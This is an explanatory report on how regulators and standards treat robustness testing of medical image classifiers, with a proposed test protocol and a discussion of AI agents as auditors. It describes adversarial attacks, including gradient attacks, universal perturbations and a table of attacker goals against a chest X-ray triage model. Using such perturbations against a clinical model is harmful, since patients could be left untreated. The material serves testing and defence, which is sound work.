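The FDA's cybersecurity guidance explains how to meet the duty. The current version, issued on 3 February 2026, replaced one from June 2025. Its recommendations aren't binding. The tests it recommends include fuzz testing and penetration testing, which the FDA's draft guidance on AI also lists as a minimum. In fuzz testing, testers send the software malformed or unexpected data, such as a truncated file, to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. In penetration testing, they try to break in.

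A classifier could pass both fuzz testing and penetration testing and still fail when pixel values change by one grey level. An attacked radiograph is a valid file with ordinary pixel values, so the software processes it normally and returns a wrong answer. The random inputs used in fuzz testing are unlikely to produce an adversarial perturbation. A penetration tester could run projected gradient descent (PGD) on the classifier, but only if the manufacturer included such attacks in the test's scope.

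Under the same FDA guidance, a manufacturer may leave an ordinary software fault unfixed if harm is small or unlikely, but a security flaw may need fixing because someone could exploit it. The lack of documented attacks on clinical classifiers is therefore a weak reason not to test them. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers explain how a device would withstand an attack that could harm several patients at once. Adding a universal perturbation to every film in an archive would be such an attack.

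### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

The FDA's more specific advice is in its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft's web page was still labeled "Not for implementation" in July 2026. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but in October it made the document a top priority for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. There was no sign of a final version by early December. The final version may have a different title, because the agency now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, according to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as 'super intelligence' going forward*.

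Manufacturers still have reason to follow the draft. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells describes a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about the security of AI devices since the draft appeared. But the firm's examples are data management, data poisoning (tampering with training data) and access to personal data, not altered images.

The FDA lists "model evasion" among the threats in the draft and defines it as crafting or modifying inputs so that a model misclassifies them. It suggests adversarial training, with an explanation of how the manufacturer handled any loss of accuracy, and strict checks that inputs fit expected patterns. The evidence supports adversarial training, within limits, but input checks would do little against small perturbations, because a film changed by one grey level still fits any reasonable pattern.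 A digital signature would reveal the change. The FDA suggests cryptographic hashes, but as protection against data poisoning.

The draft covers ordinary changes in images more fully. The FDA recommends testing robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", in proportion to the risk. This wording fits a new scanner more naturally than an attacker. The FDA also recommends reporting results separately by clinical site and by equipment, such as camera brand. After sale, manufacturers should watch for shifts in the input data and for corrupted data, but the agency generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

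Most AI devices use that route, which may discourage adversarial testing. If nobody tested the older device against adversarial attacks before its clearance, the new manufacturer has no figure to match in the comparison.

The FDA can make a test binding by writing it into the special controls for one type of device. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reported that the agency published final orders for two kinds of software on 30 November 2026. One kind analyses images from a swallowed camera, and the other predicts how tissue will respond after ablation, a treatment that destroys diseased tissue. The controls for the camera software address algorithm failure and false positives, among other risks. Special controls for chest radiograph classifiers could likewise require testing against a particular attack. The November orders formalised classifications from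 December 2023, so it can take almost three years to put such controls into the published regulations.

### What the FDA means by uncertainty

In the draft, the FDA says that information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs is important because it helps reviewers interpret them. It recommends that manufacturers give a confidence interval for every performance estimate and explain any calibration and how they chose their thresholds. It also suggests repeatability studies, which measure how much the output varies when the same measurement is repeated. The public summary of each device should describe the statistical confidence of the device's predictions, where applicable.

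Most of this guidance concerns a different kind of uncertainty from the scores that a BNN or an ensemble produces. Suppose a classifier detects 180 of 200 cases of pneumonia. Its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 94%. The interval shows how precisely the study measured average performance, but it doesn't help a radiologist decide which new films to check. Repeatability is also a poor guide to which films need checking, since a network can give the same wrong answer every time. A manufacturer could follow all these recommendations without testing whether uncertainty scores identify the classifier's errors, even on unaltered films.

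### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which should include much natural image corruption. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks including data poisoning and adversarial examples.

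The phrase "unauthorised third parties" describes a hacker in the hospital network better than a clinic that alters its own images to get paid, although the clinic is one of the more plausible attackers. A regulator could still apply the article to the clinic, because the sentence about adversarial examples does not repeat the phrase.

Article 9 requires manufacturers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance and suited to the system's purpose. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer tested and that users can expect. This could be the most valuable provision for hospitals, because they could compare classifiers on their stated robustness before buying one. But the comparison would mean little if one manufacturer had tested with FGSM and another with a well-tuned PGD attack. Article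 15 also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually solve this problem.

### How the Act combines with the device rules

The Medical Device Regulation already applies to classifiers sold in the EU. It requires software to perform repeatably and reliably, and it requires manufacturers to develop that software according to the state of the art, including for information security. It doesn't mention adversarial examples, but notified bodies, the organisations that check devices before sale, could ask about them as part of the state of the art.

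Diagnostic software is generally high-risk under the EU AI Act because EU medical device law requires a notified body to approve it. The notified body will check the AI Act's requirements as part of its usual assessment, and the manufacturer can keep one set of documents for both laws.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The EU has since postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament explains that the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are ready. It gives two new dates:

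- 2 December 2027 for "stand-alone" high-risk systems
- 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety laws

A classifier regulated as a medical device belongs in the second group, even if it is sold without any hardware, so Article 15 will not bind its manufacturer until August 2028. Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that "stand-alone" refers to systems in listed fields such as employment, education and biometrics. The Act as adopted also exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore keep using an older classifier that nobody tested under Article 15.

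AI medical devices remain high-risk after the amendments, but Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) points to a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device rules the primary framework. Depending on the final wording, Article 15 might then affect classifiers only indirectly, through requirements added to the device rules, even after the 2028 date.

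### The UK and the international principles

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which have no specific provision on adversarial examples. Regulators have recently focused largely on generative AI, which produces text or images. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. RAPS reported in *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* that officials from both agencies later discussed rules better suited to it at a conference in Boston.

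In 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice, and an international forum of device regulators issued its own version in 2025. The principles are not binding. They cover good security practices, testing under clinically relevant conditions and monitoring after release, but don't specify particular attacks or thresholds. One principle, which the FDA repeats in its draft, is to assess the "Human-AI team" and not only the model. For a classifier that refers doubtful films, this would mean counting the errors that remain after radiologists have read the referred films. Developers could also count these errors when the classifier is under attack, though the principle doesn't require it.

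### Technical standards

Manufacturers can turn to the voluntary ISO/IEC 24029 series of standards for methods of assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, describes statistical methods, which measure performance over many test inputs; formal methods, which prove properties mathematically; and empirical methods, which rely on trials and human judgement.

Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. It covers properties such as stability, which means that the output stays the same, or within set limits, throughout a defined region of inputs. A robustness certificate expresses the same idea. A manufacturer could use the standard to structure a proof that no change of up to 0.1 grey levels alters a diagnosis. The standard doesn't specify how large the region should be, so the same procedure could produce a certificate for a region too small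 to matter. Certifying large networks on full-size radiographs also remains difficult in practice.

NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy from the US standards agency, defines terms for attacks and for what the attacker knows. It helps regulators and manufacturers agree on what "white-box" means, but it is voluntary and sets no passing threshold.

A more specialised report, CR515:2025 from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, covers security issues unique to machine-learning devices. Hogan Lovells notes that the FDA has formally recognised it. Manufacturers can therefore cite it in support of an application, but they are not required to follow it. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows an officially listed "harmonised" standard will be presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act the standard covers. A harmonised standard with a detailed attack procedure could therefore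 have more practical effect than the wording of Article 15.

### Reporting guidelines

Reporting guidelines for research papers have no legal force, but journals can enforce them. The best known in this field is CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, first published in 2020 and updated in 2024. Authors who follow it describe any analysis of robustness or sensitivity, report measures of statistical uncertainty and examine the cases their model got wrong. They can complete the robustness item without testing any adversarial attack, for example by changing the brightness of the images or using images from a second scanner.

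FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline published in 2025, covers the design, testing and use of medical AI as well as reporting. Robustness is one of its six principles. Its advice on robustness sensibly focuses on real-world variation, such as differences between scanners and hospitals, but checking for such variation does not test whether a model can withstand an attack.

### What authorised devices disclose

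The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises. No one appears to have published a count of how many summaries for imaging devices report an adversarial test or uncertainty for individual cases, but audits of more basic information suggest the number would be small.

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. They found no reported study design for 323 (46.7%), no information on the demographic make-up of the data for 660 (95.5%), and no training set size for more than half. They found reported data from randomised trials for only six devices, patient outcomes for three, and some form of documented safety assessment before marketing for 195.

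Reporting was not much better for newer devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024, most of them for radiology. Complete sensitivity and specificity figures were available for fewer than a fifth. When a classifier's ordinary error rates are missing, its error rates under adversarial attack are unlikely to be available.

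Only 16.7% of these devices reported a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make agreed kinds of updates without a new application. A manufacturer might use such a plan to retrain a classifier quickly after someone finds a damaging attack.

A manufacturer may have run a test that its public summary omits, but hospitals and researchers cannot check because the full application is confidential. More detail in the summary might not fix this. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, suggest that a summary can be technically detailed and still give outsiders few ways to assess a device's fairness. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing, but the same could easily happen with robustness. A statement that a classifier "underwent adversarial testing" would be of little use unless it specified the attack and its budget.

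### From these texts to a concrete test

A tester needs much more information than any of these documents provides. The table compares the main decisions in an adversarial test with the closest existing provisions.

| Decision | FDA guidance | AI Act | Voluntary standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of attack | Model evasion, with no set method | Adversarial examples, with no set method | General families of methods and attacks |
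| Attacker's knowledge | Left to the manufacturer | Left to the manufacturer | NIST defines the categories |
| Perturbation budget | None set | None set | Left to the user |
| Attacks on the reported uncertainty | No specific test | No specific test | No requirement |
| Pass mark | Manufacturer's own criteria | Manufacturer's own thresholds | None set |

A general law can reasonably leave out such details, because the right budget may differ between a mammogram and a photograph of a mole, and a law that required tests against today's attacks would soon be out of date. At present, the company that wants to sell the device has to supply the details.

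That freedom can greatly change the result. Some of the BNNs that Feng and colleagues tested looked far more robust under FGSM than under PGD, and a manufacturer that ran only FGSM could truthfully report the higher figure as its adversarial test result. It could also report unchanged accuracy after an attack on the uncertainty estimates that had stopped the classifier from referring any cases.

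## What robustness testing should be required before clinical use?

At a minimum, a manufacturer should have to show how well its classifier performs under the blur, noise and exposure changes of ordinary practice. It should also have to publish the results of a white-box attack on both the diagnoses and the reported uncertainty. A fixed pass mark is much easier to defend for these changes than for attacks, because nobody knows how often attacks will happen. The law leaves most of these choices to manufacturers, and researchers disagree about which tests matter most.

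### Three positions

Some researchers want attack tests before any clinical use. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, calls deployment without such tests an unacceptable default, because someone who understands a model could manipulate it without the hospital knowing. The paper cites a 2019 roadmap for machine learning in health care that treats adversarial evaluation as a prerequisite. Neither requires a model to withstand the strongest known attack. Attack tests alone would miss many everyday failures, since a network can withstand changes of one grey level and still fail when a patient moves during the exposure.

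Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) argue in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* for testing under realistic corruption. They think that worst-case attacks may not represent real medical use, and that a hospital can manage a small known risk more easily than it can eliminate every possible error. Their approach would miss attacks in which someone deliberately chooses the perturbation.

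Levy and colleagues would focus mainly on network security and digital signatures, which they think can work because hospital imaging networks are closed systems. They also tell researchers to test their own defences by attacking them. Signatures alone would not detect blur or stop a clinic from altering an image before signing it.

A compromise, proposed in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, is to write down the priorities for each task and test those. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of tests on medical language models, points out that worst-case tests and clinically realistic tests measure different things. The same seems true of tests on imaging models, which is a good reason to run both.

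### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation. For an image x with true label y, it is

R(x) = Prob over δ drawn from D [ f(x + δ) = y ]

where f is the classifier, δ is the perturbation and D is the distribution that generates it, usually within a stated budget. To estimate R for one film, a tester applies many random perturbations and counts the correct answers. If 940 of 1,000 are correct, R is about 0.94.

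*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both the average R across a test set and the share of images whose R is above a threshold such as 0.99. The difference matters in a clinic because an average of 0.95 could mean that every film fails 5% of the time or that 5% of films fail every time. In the second case, repeating the exposure would not help the affected patients.

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao applied the measure to PathMNIST, the bowel tissue images that Ahmed and colleagues also used. Their ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the unaltered images correctly. The table gives probabilistic robustness, in per cent, for some of the corruptions they tried.

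| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2 | 40.7 |
| Defocus | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| Brighter | 62.8 | 67.9 |
| Darker | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Colour saturation | 77.0 | 76.9 |

The study follows the *PRBench* scoring rules, so its figure of 40.2% is the accuracy on only the images that the network classified correctly before the corruption. Accuracy on all the images under motion blur must therefore lie between about 36% and 46%, depending on how many wrong answers the blur corrected.

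This is a large drop, but its implications for hospitals are unclear. The study tested only one dataset, whose standard images are 28 by 28 pixels, so a streak a few pixels long covers much of the picture. The paper does not state how severe the blur was or how often a real microscope produces it. It concludes that probabilistic robustness is more practical than worst-case robustness, but reports no attacks for comparison. The study also did not measure uncertainty, which might have let the network flag many of the blurred images for referral.

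The choice of D is a weakness of the whole approach. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, note that testers rarely know the true distribution and often just assume a bell curve. Their alternative searches a set of permitted distributions for the one that gives the lowest score. They proved that

worst-case robustness ≤ conservative score ≤ ordinary probabilistic robustness

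If the set includes every possible distribution, the search can put all its weight on the worst perturbation, and the conservative score drops to the worst-case score. So the first two camps disagree partly about which distributions to allow. In practice the search covers only mixtures of bell curves, so the true minimum may be lower than the one it finds.

A network can score very well on random-noise tests and still have no resistance to attack. The next table shows *PRBench* results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs, in per cent. The noise columns include only images that the network classified correctly without noise, and pixel values run from 0 to 1.

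| Training | Clean accuracy | Random noise up to 0.03 | Random noise up to 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 97.6 | 47.1 | 0.0 |
| With random noise | 94.2 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 46.3 |

Training on random noise improved robustness to random noise but not to AutoAttack. Adversarial training improved both, so *PRBench* suggests that developers may have little practical need to train separately against random noise.

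The scoring rule overstates the benefit of adversarial training, though. Under the lighter noise, the standard network gets about 93 of every 100 images right, and the adversarially trained one gets about 84 because it had fewer right to begin with. Under the heavier noise, the figures are about 45 and 80. All four figures leave out any wrong answers that the noise corrected. A hospital with clean, consistent images might reasonably prefer the standard network if it had no reason to fear an attack.

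### A protocol for a triage model

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier to check chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and label each film urgent or routine. Radiologists read urgent films at once and promptly read any routine film whose uncertainty is above a threshold τ. The remaining films wait, perhaps until the next day. The seven steps below combine corruption tests with attacks on the complete system, including its referrals to radiologists.

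In the first step, the manufacturer specifies the patients, the equipment and the staff who will act on the output, and defines the harm that matters most, which here is a collapsed lung left in the routine queue. It also lists who could alter a film and why. Levy and colleagues mention patients who want treatment sooner, a motive that applies directly to triage. They also point out that an attacker can often buy the product and extract the network from it, so a white-box attack does not require an accomplice at the manufacturer.

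**Step 2 is to set the budgets in clinical terms.** A budget of 4/255 means little to a radiologist, and its meaning depends on the file format, since one grey level in an 8-bit file equals 16 in a 12-bit file.

To set the severity of corruptions, evaluators can measure blur, noise, tilt and exposure in a year of the hospital's own films and test the classifier across the range that includes 99% of them. To limit the size of attacks, they can ask radiologists to read a mix of altered and original films. The limit is the largest perturbation budget at which readings of the altered and original versions agree as often as two readings of the same original do. Repeat readings are the baseline because radiologists sometimes change their minds about an unaltered film.

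Testers should report results at several budgets up to the limit, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, because testing at a single budget can miss a sharp drop in performance just above it. If the attacker in Step 1 can only change stored files, testers should also save each attacked film in the normal format and run it through the hospital's software, which may erase very small changes.

**Step 3 is to test the model on images with random corruptions.** The corruptions should suit the type of image. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 40 types, 28 of them specific to medicine, to test models that outline structures or answer questions about scans. For the triage model, the corruptions would include patient movement, underexposure and a tilted detector.

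Suppose testers take 300 films of collapsed lungs that the model labels correctly, apply one random corruption to each, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is 3/n for n tests without a failure. One failure in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 films with no failures at all. Even 300 positive films can be hard to find. If 2% of a hospital's chest films show a collapsed lung, the testers will have to search about 15,000.

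Applying ten corruptions to each of 30 films saves effort, but if some films nearly always fail and others almost never do, testers learn little more from ten results on one film than from one. In the extreme case, they have only 30 independent tests, and the limit is 9.5%. The calculation also covers only the kinds and severities of corruption that the testers sampled.

**In step 4, testers attack both the diagnosis and the uncertainty estimate.** They can begin with transfer attacks, using substitute networks with different designs and training images. They then run black-box attacks, followed by white-box PGD with many steps and several starting points. If the model averages over random networks, the attack should follow Feng and colleagues' rules. Finally, testers should run adaptive attacks for each attacker goal that could harm patients.

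| Attacker's goal | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Make a collapsed lung look routine, with low uncertainty | The film waits unread |
| Lower the uncertainty of existing wrong answers | Errors that radiologists would have caught go through |
| Raise the uncertainty of many films | Radiologists cannot keep up with the referrals |
| Make a healthy film look urgent | One patient jumps the queue |

The 1% limit from Step 3 does not apply to attacks in general. If PGD fails on all 300 films, the testers can conclude only that this version of PGD, with these settings, would succeed on fewer than about 1% of similar films. The model may still be unsafe, because a stronger attack might succeed on every film. Random testing estimates how much of the permitted region causes errors, but an attacker needs to find only one point that does. If one perturbation in a billion causes an error, 300 random tests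 will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker may find it quickly by following the gradient.

Testers should keep strengthening the attack until extra steps, new starting points and different methods reveal no more errors, and they should report everything they tried. Even then, only a robustness certificate could prove a limit on how many errors an attack can cause.

**Step 5** is to count the patients left waiting. The main results should be the sensitivity at the threshold the hospital will use and the number of errors that remain after referral. The table shows invented results for a test set of 1,000 films, 100 of which show a collapsed lung.

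| Films | Collapsed lungs labelled urgent | Labelled routine but referred | Left in the routine queue | All routine films referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92 | 5 | 3 | 100 |
| Blurred | 80 | 15 | 5 | 300 |
| White-box attack | 40 | 2 | 58 | 60 |

Blur lowers the model's sensitivity from 92% to 80%, but referral catches most of the extra errors, so only two more patients wait. The main burden is the 200 extra films that radiologists have to read. The attack leaves 58 patients waiting, while the number of referrals falls.

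AUROC can fail to reveal this kind of failure. If a corruption lowers every film's score by the same amount, the films' ranking and the AUROC do not change. But every collapsed lung could now score below the threshold, reducing sensitivity to zero. K-accuracy has a similar limitation because it depends on the order of the findings, not on whether a score crosses the threshold.

**Step 6: Repeat the tests by site, scanner and patient group.** Networks can learn to recognise the hospital as well as the disease. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all the large general-purpose tissue-slide models it tested strongly represented which medical centre an image came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that, in that work, researchers could predict the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for nine of the ten models, and that the models'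 mistakes were linked to features shared by images from the same centre. A later comparison of 20 models found none fully robust, and correcting for differences in staining and between batches did not remove the loss of performance. These were pathology models, but a chest X-ray network could learn a scanner's characteristics in the same way.

Small groups give weak evidence. If the model passes on all 50 films of collapsed lungs from one scanner, its failure rate on such films could still be almost 6%. Testing many groups also makes it more likely that at least one of the stated limits on failure rates is wrong. With 20 independent groups and 95% confidence in each limit, that chance could be as high as 64%. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in all 20 groups, testers would need about 600 films without a failure in each group, instead of 300. Few hospitals could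 collect that many, so manufacturers would have to pool films across sites and report which groups remain poorly tested.

**Step 7: Retesting after updates.** How a model is updated can affect its robustness. Cui and colleagues found that segmentation models adapted with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, lost nearly twice as much performance under perturbation as models whose weights were all retrained. A new scanner, image-processing step or referral threshold should also trigger a retest. Testers must compute new perturbations for the updated network, because reusing the old perturbed images would only test whether the old attack transfers.

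### Who should run the tests?

The manufacturer has the weights and code, so it can run the strongest attack most easily. It also has the most to lose from a bad result. Even honest developers can fail to test their own systems adequately. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial images that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

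Voluntary outside testing has not worked well either. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, reports that its research team offered several times to test companies' commercial models with attacks and explained that the results would show how to improve the products, but no company agreed. Outsiders could still submit altered images through a product's normal interface, but that allows only black-box attacks, and the company might notice the unusual queries.

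*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022), written from a hospital nuclear medicine department, argues that vendors and users should share responsibility for checking a model. For the triage model, the manufacturer could sensibly run the whole protocol, and an independent laboratory could repeat the white-box attacks under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory should be free to design its own attacks, since a developer can easily tune a model to pass a fixed list. Each hospital would then run the corruption tests on its own films, which the manufacturer and laboratory don't have.

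### How could a regulator justify a pass mark?

The pass mark for corruptions can be based on an estimate of harm. Suppose the hospital takes 50,000 chest films a year, 1,000 of them show a collapsed lung, and 3% of films are noticeably blurred. About 30 collapsed lungs a year will appear on blurred films. In the invented results above, blur raises the share of patients left waiting from 3% to 5%, so about three more patients would be left waiting every five years. The hospital can weigh that harm against the delays that triage prevents.

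Nobody can do the same calculation for attacks without knowing how many will occur. A regulator could instead ask what good developers can already achieve. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) retrained only the last layer of existing networks to detect fractures in X-rays. Others had trained these networks on everyday photographs, and had trained most of the networks to resist attack. Under PGD with a budget of four grey levels, the standard network's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 0%, while the best robust network's fell from 99.2% to 87.0%. It seems fair to ask why a manufacturer should sell a network that scores 0% if an alternative that takes little extra training scores 87%.

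An accuracy of 87% still means an error on about one film in eight. Najafi and colleagues used only one type of attack, and a stronger one might lower the accuracy substantially. Any pass mark based on such results would need regular revision.

A single combined score is a poor basis for approval. The score Eniolade uses gives 35% of the weight to resistance to FGSM and divides the rest among privacy, calibration and a test of distance to the decision boundary. A model needs 80 points out of 100 for a "production" verdict and 65 for a "conditional" one. A model with no resistance to FGSM and perfect marks on everything else would score 65 and receive conditional approval. Eniolade acknowledges that nobody has independently validated the weights and thresholds.

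The most defensible policy would set a minimum score on corrupted images and require the full results of adversarial attack tests to be published. Regulators should also set a minimum score on attack tests where nobody will read the image soon or where the person supplying it gains from a particular answer. In other settings, a prompt reading by a radiologist and a digitally signed image could reasonably make up for a weak result on those tests.

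### The cost, and AI agents as auditors

Computing power is a small part of the cost. Attacking 1,000 films at four perturbation budgets, for four goals, with five starting points and 100 steps each, takes 8 million gradient calculations. A graphics processor that does 200 a second would finish in about 11 hours, or a little over two days for an ensemble of five networks. Labelled films, radiologists' time and people who can design an adaptive attack cost far more. Eniolade estimates that a manual audit takes weeks, and many hospitals have nobody who could do one.

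AI agents may be able to do some of this work. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes one called ModelAuditor. Users tell it where they plan to deploy a classifier, and it selects suitable corruptions from a list of 22, runs the tests and writes a report. An audit took five to ten minutes on a laptop and cost less than 50 cents. Retraining chest X-ray networks with the changes it recommended improved their AUROC on films from other hospitals.

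ModelAuditor does not test models against attacks, and Kuhn and Buettner say that simulated changes can never be exhaustive. ModelAuditor's written reports also need checking. Modest changes in brightness lowered a melanoma classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47, which means it missed more than half of melanomas, but the report's warning was that the model would miss "every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting.

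Eniolade gave agents a clinical model, patient data and written instructions for four security tests, including FGSM. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, at total costs of $12 and $8 respectively. The older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18 and cost $27. In most of its failures, it stopped before writing the results to a file. In one, it calculated all four parts of a score correctly but combined them into 34.84 instead of 56.84.

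This shows that agents can follow an audit plan, but the plan included pseudocode for every attack, and the models were small and used tabular data, not images. An agent can also follow the plan correctly and still run a weak test. Some of the audited models received a perfect score for resisting FGSM, but the attack took its gradients from a simpler substitute model. As Eniolade admits, the perfect score might only mean that those gradients were useless for attacking the audited models.

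Designing an attack on an unfamiliar defence is harder. In the final version of their study, Carlini and colleagues report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as teaching exercises but only 37% of those in real research code. In an earlier version, the best single agent broke 21% of the defences in research code. Agents available in December 2026 are far more capable than those of early 2025, so these figures are probably out of date, but no newer score seems to be public.

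AI agents are well suited to attacking image classifiers because anyone can check a successful attack by running the altered images through the classifier. A failure to find one is much harder to interpret. Before accepting an agent's report that it found no successful attack, a hospital or regulator should ask for the same agent's results on an undefended network of the same design. If the agent can't break that network either, its failure to break the product is little evidence that the product is robust.
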